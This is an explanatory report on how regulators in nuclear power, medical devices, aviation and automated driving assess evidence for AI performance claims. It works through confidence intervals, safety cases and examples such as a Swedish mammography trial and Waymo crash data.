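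Assuming that the AI fails also exposes weak designs. If the scanner checked only what the AI picks out, as in the design ONR describes, the calculation would show all 200 items going straight to the low-level route, making the gap obvious. Using the 80% figure instead would give 40 items a year, which is just as unacceptable but easier to mistake for a problem that a better model could solve.

The operator can still use the uncredited 80% detection rate to monitor the AI without running a special test. In a normal year, the scanner should catch about 40 items that the AI missed. If it catches 80, the AI's detection rate has probably fallen to about 60%.

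### What assessors ask for

The amount of evidence depends on the consequences of failure, the freedom the AI has to act, and how easily someone would notice a mistake. Adelard combines the first and last of these in a proposed rating of the risk of deployment:

| | No impact on safety functions | Minor impact | Significant impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors or people can detect the AI's failures | Low | Low | Medium |
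| Failures are hard or impossible to detect | Low | Medium | High |

A conventional risk table has the frequency of failure along one side. Adelard left it out because it is hard to determine for AI, particularly for inputs unlike the training data, and because it may change whenever someone retrains the model. A dutyholder's good test score therefore doesn't lower the system's rating, but a scanner that catches the AI's mistakes might.

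Adelard separately rates autonomy as low for systems that only inform or advise people, medium for those with limited control over equipment, and high for fully autonomous ones. It warns that these levels are relative, since an advisory system could still be very dangerous if it misled operators during a critical operation. The 2023 sandbox participants added two considerations, the complexity of the application and whether the model continues to learn in service. They thought continuously learning systems were unlikely to be justifiable for any safety use.

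At the low end, the dutyholder mainly has to show that the AI can't interfere with safety functions. This takes more work than it might seem, because the AI's effects can be indirect, as with the turbine. An assessor could reasonably ask what else in the plant uses the AI's output and what happens if that output is wrong for a month before anyone notices.

In the middle cases, the argument depends on the safeguards around the AI. ONR and the Environment Agency propose a hazard analysis for every way operators might use the system. They also want the system to enter a safe state automatically when the AI fails, leaving enough time for a person to decide what to do next. A dutyholder that moves a model to a new job should assume that the old training data are inadequate unless it can show otherwise. Adelard thinks the training and test data need their own justification, showing that they are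 relevant to the application, accurate, and sufficient to cover the operating domain.

Assessors also have to examine the monitors. Software that detects unfamiliar inputs usually depends on the same training data as the model, so it has many of the same weaknesses, and Adelard advises against relying on it heavily. A simple limit on the output is easier to trust, but a limit tight enough to exclude every dangerous output may also exclude many useful ones, leaving little reason to install the AI.

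At the high end, the three regulators' expectations depend largely on whether anyone has time to check the AI's output. If an AI tool helps to design a safety system, engineers can verify its output before they use it, and the regulators want a robust verification process. If the AI controls a plant in real time, either it has to work or a more robust system has to deal with its failures. The regulators add that in some applications the consequences may be so serious that it would be very hard to justify using AI at all.

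A human check needs the same scrutiny as an engineered one, because its reliability may change once the AI is in use. An inspector who finds 90% of defects when working alone may look less carefully after seeing the AI get 1,000 films right. If the inspector then finds only 70%, the number of missed defects has tripled. A safety case that assumes the AI always fails, but still credits the inspector with the old 90%, is less cautious than it looks. The assessor should ask for the inspector's detection rate measured with the AI in use, including on films where the AI is wrong.

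### The case against assuming failure

Assuming that an AI component is certain to fail ignores evidence of how well it performs. Human inspectors of plant structures find about 90% of defects, according to the 2023 sandbox report. Suppose an AI system that would replace them finds 95% in a careful test. If the safety case credits the inspectors with 90% and the AI with nothing, the calculation shows the inspectors missing 10 defects in every 100 and the AI missing all 100, although the AI would probably miss only about 5.

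An assessor could give partial credit instead. The illustrative weld system has a miss rate of at most 8% at 95% confidence. Treat that bound as the true rate, and suppose the assessor sees a 10% chance that the test films don't represent the plant, in which case the system might miss everything:

P(miss) ≤ 0.9 × 0.08 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.172

This is far from 1, and would reduce the number of undetected defects by a factor of nearly six. If the assessor sees a 50% chance that the films are unrepresentative, the result is 0.54 and the reduction is less than a factor of two. The 10% is hard to justify, since no test on those films can supply it. The calculation also leaves out any cause that could make both the system and the next safeguard fail. Still, few assessors who had read the evidence would believe that the system misses every defect, so a failure probability of 1 is a cautious convention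 rather than an estimate.

The convention could also keep people in danger. Technicians at a glovebox receive some radiation during normal work, whereas the harm from a robot depends on a failure that may never happen. The three regulators accept this point and suggest that the risk of the AI damaging the container may be negligible compared with the benefit of a lower dose to operators. Adelard's argument that AI can remove larger risks than it adds would also apply here.

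A break-even calculation can sometimes show which of two risks is smaller without the AI failure probability that regulators say nobody can produce. Suppose, with invented figures, that manual work carries a 1 in 2,000 chance each year that radiation will eventually kill one of the crew, and that a breach of the container would have a 1 in 100 chance of killing someone. The robot is then safer as long as breaches happen less than once in 20 years. If the walls can withstand the strongest push the robot's arms can deliver, engineers can support the claim that breaches are this rare by testing the walls, so assuming that the AI fails every day doesn't rule out the robot.

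Assuming that the AI fails does more damage where nothing else can do its job. An extra AI layer that can't make matters worse may still be installed without credit, and workers would benefit even though the calculation wouldn't show it. But the ALARP test weighs the layer's cost against the risk it removes. If the AI is assumed to remove no risk, the test would seem never to require it, however many accidents it might prevent. A dutyholder deciding whether to install an AI safeguard should therefore use a realistic estimate of its benefit, and assume failure only when checking that the plant is safe without it.

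According to ONR, the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority estimates that automated sorting could save more than £400 million in storing and disposing of waste, as well as removing people from harm. Savings of that size give a dutyholder a strong reason to argue for credit before it has evidence from its own waste.

The 2023 advice was to assume failure only until better methods exist, and an uncredited system can collect some of the evidence those methods would need. In three years with an unchanged model, the waste sorter would process about 600 intermediate-level items, enough to measure its miss rate to within about three percentage points. The count would leave out any item that both the sorter and the scanner missed, so someone would still have to put shielded test items through both machines to find out whether they miss the same ones.

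## What must be declared about AI performance in medical devices and under the EU AI Act?

Medical regulators have to judge an AI component's performance figure itself, because hospitals buy scan-reading software for how well it reads scans. On a nuclear site, engineers can add a strong container or a second scanner and then assume that the AI fails, but makers of medical devices rarely have that option.

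### What the US regulator asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, gives its fullest advice on reporting AI performance in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a January 2025 draft that it has not yet finalised. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed finalising it as a second-tier goal. In October 2026, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that this had become a top priority, along with a first draft of advice on generative AI, the subject of a discussion paper that the FDA (2026) had put out for comment in August. Even the final version will contain only recommendations. In FDA guidance, "should" marks a suggestion, and a maker may satisfy the law in another way.

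The FDA wants a confidence interval with every performance estimate. For the main results, the maker sets a goal before the study, and the lower end of a 95% two-sided interval usually has to reach it. A point estimate alone generally isn't enough. This requirement is slightly stricter than the weld target, which used a one-sided bound. A two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so supporting a 90% detection rate takes at least 36 cases with no misses, rather than 29. If the data include several scans of the same patient, the calculation also has to allow for the correlation between them.

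The maker should keep the test data away from the developers and generally collect them at different sites from the training data. Otherwise, a model could score well by recognising a hospital's name on its X-rays, or the ruler that doctors placed beside suspicious moles. Collecting test data from at least three US sites in different regions may be appropriate. The maker should also explain any differences between the version it tested and the version it sells.

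Some devices reject poor-quality images before the model processes them, which can inflate the score. Suppose 1,000 patients have a skin disease, the software rejects 100 of their photographs, and the model detects the disease in 855 of the other 900. The maker could report a detection rate of 95%. The FDA recommends also calculating the worst case, which counts every rejected image as a failure and here gives 85.5%. The illustrative weld workstation, which rejects films with the wrong scanner settings, would need a similar check.

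The FDA wants results broken down by sex, age, race, ethnicity, severity of disease, hospital and equipment. A maker that claims a specific level of performance for one group needs enough patients in that group to support the claim statistically. For the other groups, it needs only reasonable numbers. When a doctor makes the final decision, the main evidence for an imaging device is typically a reader study, which compares how doctors perform with and without the device. A score for the model alone can't show whether doctors follow its correct answers or notice its wrong ones.

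The labelling, which includes the instructions for use, should give users the results, the source and size of the test data, and all known limitations. If users can change the operating point, it should give the performance at each setting. For most devices, the public can also read a summary of the evidence on the FDA's website. The FDA suggests including a model card, which briefly describes the model, its performance and its limits. However, it warns that telling users about a significant risk may not be enough to control it. If a device often misses a disease in older patients, it will still miss those cases after a warning is added to the manual.

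### The FDA's worked example

The draft includes a sample summary for an invented device that screens heart recordings for "Disease X". The test covered 25,000 patients from five health systems, of whom 5,000 had the disease. The device found 4,200 of those 5,000, a sensitivity of 84% (82.9% to 85%), and wrongly flagged 3,400 of the other 20,000. About 55% of the patients it flagged therefore had the disease (the positive predictive value). The lower limits had to be at least 75% for sensitivity and 50% for positive predictive value, and the device met both goals.

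The summary then gives the result as patient counts. Of 1,000 patients, 200 have the disease. The device correctly flags 168 of these and wrongly flags 136 of the healthy patients. These counts are easier to understand than percentages, but they apply only where one patient in five has the disease. If one in 50 had it, the device would flag about 17 patients correctly and about 167 wrongly, and the positive predictive value would fall from 55% to 9%. A maker who states a positive predictive value should therefore also state how common the disease was among the patients tested.

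The sample summary contains a mistake that assessors should look for in real ones. Its table comparing the device with an older one already on the market uses the new device's sensitivity on data that the developers set aside for tuning the model. That figure is 87%, compared with 82% for the older device. The independent test gave 84%, which reduces the lead from five percentage points to two and falls within the older device's interval of 78% to 85%.

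The results for subgroups also need checking. The draft leaves their intervals blank because the example is fictitious, but they can be estimated. At one hospital, the positive predictive value was 51.4%. If a fifth of its roughly 5,340 patients had the disease, the lower limit would be about 49%, just below the goal that the device met overall. The smallest ethnic group made up 0.3% of the sample, or 75 patients, of whom perhaps 15 had the disease. If the device found 13 of those, the interval for its sensitivity would run from about 60% to 98%.

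### Changes approved in advance

Makers often want to retrain a model after the FDA has authorised the device. The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), lets them include a plan of intended changes in the original application. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains that, once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can update the device without a new application for each change it covers.

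The plan has to describe the changes, explain how the maker will carry them out and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. For example, the maker of a scan reader might plan to retrain it for a new type of scanner. The maker could commit to releasing the new version under the plan only if the lower limit for sensitivity is at least 90% on the new scanner and performance on the old ones hasn't fallen. The plan should also specify where fresh test data for each new version will come from.

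### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act covers many industries, and its declaration duties are legally binding for systems it classes as high-risk. An AI-based medical device generally falls into this class if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The maker must declare that level, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also give the tested and expected accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. When appropriate, they must report performance for specific groups of people and describe the training and test data. They must also list any changes to the system's performance that the maker had planned at the time of the first assessment.

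Annex IV of the Act requires the maker to record in the technical file where the data came from, how they were labelled and cleaned, and how the system was tested, with signed and dated test reports. The file must state the accuracy for specific groups as well as overall, and explain why the chosen measures suit the system. It must also include the risk management system and the plan for monitoring the product after sale. The maker keeps this file for the authorities, so a hospital normally sees only the instructions. An assessor might therefore learn from the test reports that the sample was very small, while the buyer never finds out.

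### When the duties begin

The EU postponed these duties in an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates. For stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment or education, the duties now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products covered by their own EU safety legislation, including medical devices, they begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than in the original Act. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* also lists a new mechanism for relief in particular sectors, so the duties on device makers could still change.

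The Act exempts systems placed on the market before the relevant date unless their design later changes significantly. A hospital could be using an AI scan reader in 2030 that has never needed a declaration under the Act. However, the EU's medical device rules already require makers of diagnostic devices to state the limits of the devices' accuracy.

The Act leaves much of the detail about measurement to technical standards. A maker that follows a standard the EU has formally adopted for the Act can presume it meets the corresponding duty. The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, were already behind schedule when the European Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, and they hoped to have the main standards ready around the end of 2026. Until the EU adopts a standard on accuracy, each maker has to choose and defend its own method.

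### What the Act leaves open

The Act doesn't mention confidence intervals. A maker could apparently declare a sensitivity of 95% after testing either 20 or 2,000 patients with the disease, and the hospital might not know how many were tested.

The Act arguably requires an interval anyway, though the text doesn't settle the question and assessors could reasonably disagree. Article 13 requires complete information and the accuracy that users can expect, and a score from 20 patients is a poor guide to that accuracy.

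The Act doesn't specify which measure to use, so a maker could declare overall accuracy, which looks high whenever a disease is rare. The main protection against this is that the maker has to justify its choice of measure in the technical file. The Act also sets no minimum accuracy and doesn't specify when results for separate groups are "appropriate". It doesn't settle whether the declared figure should describe the model alone or a doctor using it, and the two figures can be very different.

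### How much makers have published

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* reviewed the public summaries for 691 devices that the FDA had cleared before it issued the 2025 draft. The summaries omitted the sample size for 53.3% of the devices, the study design for 46.7% and the number of test sites for 81.6%. Only 31 summaries (4.5%) described patients' demographic characteristics, and six reported a randomised trial.

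For more than half of the devices, the summary didn't give the total number of patients. Where the summaries gave a sample size, it ranged from 5 to 374,160, with a median of 300. If 60 of 300 patients have a disease and a device finds 54 of them, its sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 80% to 96%. A reader who knows these counts can calculate the interval even if the maker left it out.

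The audit covers public summaries, so the FDA may have seen evidence that it didn't publish. That would reassure a hospital about the FDA's decision, but it wouldn't help the hospital judge whether a device suits its own patients.

Published studies have a similar gap. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* collected 545 validation studies of radiology products from a research database and a public register. Researchers gave the number of patients by age, sex or ethnicity in 392 of them, but in only 77 of those did they also report how well the product worked in those groups. In the other 315, they evidently knew their patients' demographics but didn't publish results for each group.

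*Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found that none of the Japan-approved products it examined had published results by age, sex or ethnicity. Three products (15%) reported results by scanner brand. One of these, which detects lung nodules, had a sensitivity of 65% on one brand and 69% on another, and its false alarms ranged from 1.3 to 2.0 per patient across brands. A hospital would want to know which figures apply to its own scanner.

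### The Swedish mammography trial

Some devices have much better evidence. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of two screening methods. In the standard method, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, AI determined whether one or two radiologists read each examination and helped them find suspicious areas. The researchers randomly assigned women to the two methods between April 2021 and December 2022, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

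Some of the women had interval cancers, which are breast cancers diagnosed between screenings or within two years of the last one. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives the interval cancer rates, and epocrates gives the sensitivity and specificity. The approximate numbers of cancers in the table follow from those figures.

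| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | about 338 | about 262 |
| Interval cancers | about 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | about 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity (share of these cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

A performance statement based on the trial might read as follows. The intervals are approximate and come from the counts in the table.

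> Transpara 1.7.0 sorts screening mammograms for reading by one or two radiologists and helps them find suspicious areas. In a randomised trial of 105,915 women in Sweden, radiologists using it found about 338 of 420 cancers at screening (80.5%; 95% confidence interval 76% to 84%). Pairs of radiologists without it found about 262 of 355 (73.8%; 69% to 78%). Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Interval cancers were 12% less common with the AI, but this may be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The figures describe radiologists working with this version of the software. The trial did not measure how well the software works alone or whether its use prevents deaths.

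Hall (2026) names the product and version in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*. Gommers and colleagues list a cancer charity, regional cancer centres and the Swedish government as funders, so the software's maker did not fund the study.

The trial mainly tested whether the AI-supported method leads to noticeably more interval cancers. It used a non-inferiority design, in which researchers choose in advance how much worse the new method could be and still be acceptable, then check whether the data rule out anything worse. The AI-supported method passed. This matters because interim results had also shown that it cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

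Passing doesn't show that the AI reduces interval cancers. That claim would require the whole interval to lie below zero change, but it extends to an 18% rise. If the true reduction were 12%, a trial would need roughly 1.2 million women to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it. Hall's article highlights a 16% lower rate of invasive interval cancers, but these are a subset of the same 175 or so cases, and chance could easily produce a difference that size.

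The difference in sensitivity is statistically significant. If the two methods were equally sensitive, a gap at least this large would occur about three times in 100. However, part of the gap comes from how researchers calculate sensitivity, because finding more cancers at screening raises it even if the number of interval cancers stays the same. If screening had found 338 cancers and the number of interval cancers had stayed at 93, sensitivity would have been 78.4%, so the extra detections alone account for more than two-thirds of the gain.

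Those extra detections may or may not have helped the women. The groups were randomly assigned and almost the same size, so they should have contained about the same number of cancers, but doctors found about 65 more in the AI group. Without AI, some of these would probably have been found at a later screening, when they might have been harder to treat. Others may have been growing so slowly that they would never have caused harm, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily. Later screening rounds could help distinguish these cases, because earlier detection should leave fewer cancers to find in the AI group.

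Readers can also misstate what the trial tested. The AI in the trial still sent some examinations to two radiologists, so the result doesn't support a programme in which one radiologist reads everything, even though epocrates suggests in its clinical summary that single reading with AI may be a viable alternative to double reading. An engineer also couldn't use the 19.5% of cancers missed at screening as the software's failure rate in a risk calculation, because the radiologists contributed to both the detections and the misses.

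A hospital elsewhere that wants to use the figures needs evidence that its conditions are similar. Women in the Swedish programme usually attend every 18 months to two years. With a longer gap, more cancers would have time to appear between screenings, and the measured sensitivity would probably fall even with the same software and equally skilled radiologists. A newer version of the software might perform better or worse, so the hospital should ask the maker for a comparison of the two versions on the same mammograms.

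## How do aviation and road-vehicle authorities examine claims about AI performance?

Aviation authorities judge how software was developed instead of asking for a failure rate, because nobody can show by testing that a program fails less than once in a billion hours. They are now trying to extend that approach to trained models. Road authorities agreed in June 2026 on a regulation that requires a safety case for automated driving but sets no maximum crash rate.

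### Levels instead of failure rates

The rules for large airliners limit how often each kind of failure may happen, depending on how severe it would be. A catastrophic failure must happen less than once in a billion flight hours, a hazardous one less than once in ten million, and a major one less than once in 100,000. Engineers can estimate these rates for pumps and valves from records of how often they wear out, but not for software.

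DO-178C, the industry standard that American and European authorities accept for airborne software, therefore gives each program a level of development rigour. The level depends on the worst effect the program's failure could have on the aircraft:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition, shown to change the outcome by itself |
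| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every decision, with each possible outcome |
| C | Major | 62 | Every line of code |
| D | Minor | 26 | No requirement |
| E | None | 0 | No requirement |

Suppose a program lowers the landing gear if the lever is down and the aircraft is below a certain speed. At Level C, one test in which the gear comes down could cover the code. Level B requires a second test in which the gear stays up, for instance because the lever is up. A program that ignored speed would pass both tests. Level A requires a third test, with the lever down and the aircraft too fast, which would expose the mistake.

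Under DO-178C, engineers can't convert a software level into a failure rate. An aircraft's safety analysis records that a program met Level A and gives no probability that the developers overlooked something. British nuclear inspectors also examine how developers worked, but then decide whether that work supports a particular number. With the aviation method, engineers avoid stating a number that nobody could defend, but they also can't say how much safer a Level A program is than a Level C one.

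The method also depends on correct requirements. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the flight-control software did what its requirements specified, but those requirements were dangerous. For a trained model, developers can't write complete requirements. Coverage tests also lose most of their value, because the program that runs a neural network mostly multiplies and adds numbers in a loop. Developers can exercise nearly every line of it with a single photograph and learn almost nothing about the weights.

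### What Europe proposes for trained models

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants developers to use what it calls learning assurance to make up for the missing link between requirements and code. The approach comes from a series of concept papers, including EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. Level 1 covers AI that assists a person, and Level 2 covers AI that works together with one. A proposed third issue of the paper adds Level 3, advanced automation, where EASA expects that the human may be remote or absent.

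An aircraft might use a model that finds the runway in camera pictures and shows the pilots whether they are lined up with it. The developers first define the model's operating domain, which might be paved runways in daylight with at least five kilometres of visibility. They then set requirements for the data. The pictures must be accurately labelled, traceable to their source and representative of the whole domain, so if the domain includes wet runways facing a low sun, the data must too. The developers must also keep the test pictures separate from the training pictures.

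Finally, they need evidence that the model's performance carries over to new inputs. EASA's concept papers ask for a quantified generalisation bound, which is a limit on how much worse the model could do on new inputs than on the data in hand. A textbook version is:

true error rate ≤ training error rate + √[(ln *H* + ln(1/*δ*)) ÷ 2*n*]

Here *H* is the number of different models that training could have produced, *n* is the number of independent training examples, and *δ* is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. A network with a million weights of 32 bits each has 2 to the power 32 million possible forms, so ln *H* is about 22 million. With a million pictures and a *δ* of 0.05, the added term is 3.3, so the bound guarantees only that the error rate is below 330%, which is useless. Reducing the term to one percentage point would take about 110 billion pictures.

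A separate test set gives a much tighter bound. If the developers stopped changing the model before anyone ran the test, *H* is 1, and with 10,000 independent pictures the term added to the test error falls to about 1.2 percentage points. Researchers have derived bounds from training data that are tighter than the textbook one, but for most developers the separate test will be stronger evidence.

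Either calculation is valid only if the pictures come from the same mix of conditions as the flights. Ten thousand frames from 40 landings don't count as 10,000 independent pictures, and no formula can account for a type of runway missing from the data. An assessor therefore learns more from checking how the developers defined and sampled the domain than from checking the arithmetic of the bound.

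EASA turned these ideas into a formal rule proposal, NPA 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The proposal also responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that it covers Levels 1 and 2 and that its framework is generic. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to the rules for each aviation domain. Until that is done, a developer has to agree the terms for its model with the authority case by case.

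The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has been less specific. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is a plan of work and creates no requirements. The FAA wants to build on existing aviation rules, begin with lower-risk uses and rely on industry standards where it can. It distinguishes "learned" AI, whose training ends before it enters service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing during operation. Assessors can examine a learned model as a fixed product, much as they examine other software, but a learning model might change after they approve it.

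### The United Nations regulation on automated driving

The UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted the first worldwide regulation of automated driving systems on 24 June 2026 (Gardner, 2026, *UN automated driving regulation*). It has two parallel texts, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, because countries belong to two different vehicle agreements (Bennett Jones, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*). The secretary of the UN working party told AFP that he expected entry into force in January 2027 (CTV News, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*).

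The United States backed the adoption of the global technical regulation, but this doesn't make it American law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road safety regulator, explains that each country in the underlying agreement starts its own process to adopt all or part of the regulation. A country that decides it can't do so must explain why in writing.

Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the vehicle's life. The audit matters because driving software changes often, and an authority that has examined one version needs some reason to believe the company will test the next one properly. An auditor might pick a near miss from the previous year and ask who reported it, who decided whether to change the software, and what tests followed. The regulation prohibits the software from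 modifying itself by learning on the road, so the auditor always has a fixed version to ask about.

The maker also submits a safety case. Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), which describes the draft, says the case's claims, arguments and evidence must show that the remaining risk is below "unreasonable", and that authorities may audit the maker or order tests. Gardner adds that the evidence must combine simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. The assessor can then run confirmatory tests. The European Commission's *Proposal to explain 8.3.3.1. of the draft UN Regulation* (2026) would let the assessor consider the maker's safety claims when choosing scenarios. For example, the assessor could test a claim that the car copes with cyclists at night.

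### An acceptance criterion without a number

The regulation requires a vehicle to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver, but doesn't translate this into a crash rate. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, one of the drafting group's chairs said when presenting the regulation in March 2026 that it relies more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on pass/fail criteria.

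Proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats the competent driver as a general comparator. Manufacturers have to explain how they apply it. They could, for example, start from crash statistics or from a model of how a good driver behaves, and the guidance does not treat any one approach as better than the others.

The choice of which human drivers to compare against can decide the result. Suppose, using invented figures, that all drivers in a city average four injury crashes per million miles, and those who are sober and watching the road average two. An automated vehicle with three would do better than the average driver but worse than the attentive one. An assessor who sees only "25% safer than human drivers" can't tell which comparison the maker made. A "competent and careful" driver seems closer to the attentive driver, but crash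 records rarely show how many miles people drove while sober and attentive.

The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles gives an indicative target of one death per ten million hours of operation, but lets makers use other measures. At an average of 30 mph, this target is one death in 300 million miles. By the rule of three, a maker would need about 900 million miles without a death to show that it meets this target at 95% confidence. Technical guidance from the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, has an appendix on safety targets and acceptance criteria.

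The UN regulation sets neither a crash rate nor a standard confidence level, so the maker has to propose and defend both. It does directly address uncertainty from testing by requiring test environments, including virtual ones, to meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). A million simulated miles are weak evidence if the simulated rain doesn't affect the sensors as real rain does.

### What a UL 4600 assessor looks for

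UL 4600, the standard for autonomous products that uses safety performance indicators, gives more detailed guidance on judging a case without a pass mark. It requires an independent assessment, which people inside the company may carry out if they are sufficiently independent of those who wrote the case. Most of the standard is long lists of topics that the safety case has to address, such as faulty sensors, unusual road users and poor maintenance. It doesn't prescribe a crash rate or a set of road tests. Developers can't omit the mandatory items, but they may depart from many of the others if they give a reason that the assessor judges good enough.

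For a trained component, the assessor examines how the developers collected and labelled the data, whether they kept the test data separate, and whether small changes to an input cause the model to make errors. The assessor also has to check that the argument is coherent and that the indicators would reveal a false assumption once the vehicle is in service.

An assessor can complete all these checks without learning the vehicle's crash rate. The lists help most with hazards that might otherwise be forgotten, such as road works. The safety case should explain how the car recognises a closed lane and what it does if the cones have been knocked over. But a plausible explanation may still be wrong, so the developer also needs evidence from the road.

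### RAND's 275 million miles

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the American research organisation RAND calculated how much road evidence it would take to show that driverless cars are no deadlier than human drivers. Americans at the time suffered 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three:

3.00 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

To support a claim of at most about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles at 95% confidence, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two to about 580 million. To estimate the death rate to within 20% in either direction, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years.

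Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Although this is close to RAND's 275 million, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over that distance at the rate RAND used, which is too few for a useful comparison. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles to test for a difference in fatal crashes, and it doesn't publish a separate result for them.

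### How Waymo compares its cars with people

Waymo compares crashes in which anybody was reported injured, whoever was at fault. Its cars had 0.67 such crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers. The published rates imply that Waymo's cars had about 183 of these crashes, and that human drivers would have had about 1,024 over the same distance.

| | RAND's calculation | Waymo's comparison |
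|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Deaths | Crashes with any reported injury |
| Evidence | 275 million hypothetical miles with no deaths | About 183 crashes in 271.3 million real miles |
| Human comparator | All US driving | Drivers on surface streets in the same areas |
| Conclusion | The death rate is no higher than the human rate | The injury-crash rate is 82% lower than the human rate |

Waymo calculates 95% intervals for its crash rates with an exact Poisson method, which suits counts of rare events. For 183 crashes, the interval is 0.58 to 0.78 crashes per million miles, or a reduction of 79% to 85% if the human rate is exactly right. Crashes with a serious injury or a death were 95% less common than with human drivers. The interval for that reduction is wider, at roughly 85% to 99%, because Waymo had only about three such crashes, where human drivers would have had 58.

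The human crash rate is harder to establish than the Waymo rate. Analysts started with police records from the counties where Waymo operates and left out freeways. They then gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most, because crash rates vary a lot within a city. They also had to use the same unit for both rates. A collision between two human drivers is one crash but two crashed vehicles. Nationally, there are about 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles and 3.3 crashed vehicles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so comparing its rate with the 1.9 figure would make it look much worse than it is.

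Many people don't report minor crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate, assuming that 32% go unreported. The 32% is a national estimate with no uncertainty interval, and it may not suit every city. Without the adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%. The comparison doesn't adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night, and it includes drunk and distracted human drivers. These choices affect the percentage, but the human rate would have to be more than five times too high to explain the whole difference.

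*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, a research institute that American insurers fund, supports the same conclusion with a different threshold for which crashes count. IIHS researchers included only crashes serious enough that a driver would probably have to report them to the police, and found 64 in about 50 million driverless miles. They judged the crashes themselves but relied on Waymo for the mileage.

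Waymo claimed more than its data support when it announced the results in September 2026. It called them "unequivocal" and wrote that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries. The figure is the difference between the observed number of crashes and an estimate of the number human drivers would have had. Chance alone could move it by about 30 in either direction, and the adjustment for unreported crashes affects it far more. It is a reasonable best guess, but "at least" presents it as a minimum.

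The 82% is also an average over many versions of the software. If the version that drove the last 20 million miles had crashed at twice the usual rate, there would have been about 13 more crashes in total, and the reduction would have fallen only from 82% to 81%. Waymo says that a claim to be "safe enough" belongs in the safety case it completes before releasing a new version, and that it uses the crash data afterwards to check whether the process worked.

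### California's freeway decision

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101, south of San Francisco, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another Waymo car appeared to try to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Effective 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety".

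Nobody was hurt in the closure and the cars hit nothing, so the incident added no crashes to Waymo's figures. Even a collision with an injury would have left the 82% figure unchanged, because that comparison covers only surface streets. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles to make a separate freeway comparison.

The DMV acted on a particular behaviour and its recurrence. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that Waymo cars had already driven into construction zones on 18 May, and that restrictions and corrective actions had followed. In June, the company recalled nearly 4,000 cars to fix the problem. A safety case for freeway driving needs a claim that the cars stay out of closed lanes, and after May it also needed a claim that the correction worked. One clear counterexample would refute either claim, however many miles the fleet has driven without a crash. The people at risk also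 differ from those represented in the fleet's average, since workers in a closed lane rely on traffic staying out of it.

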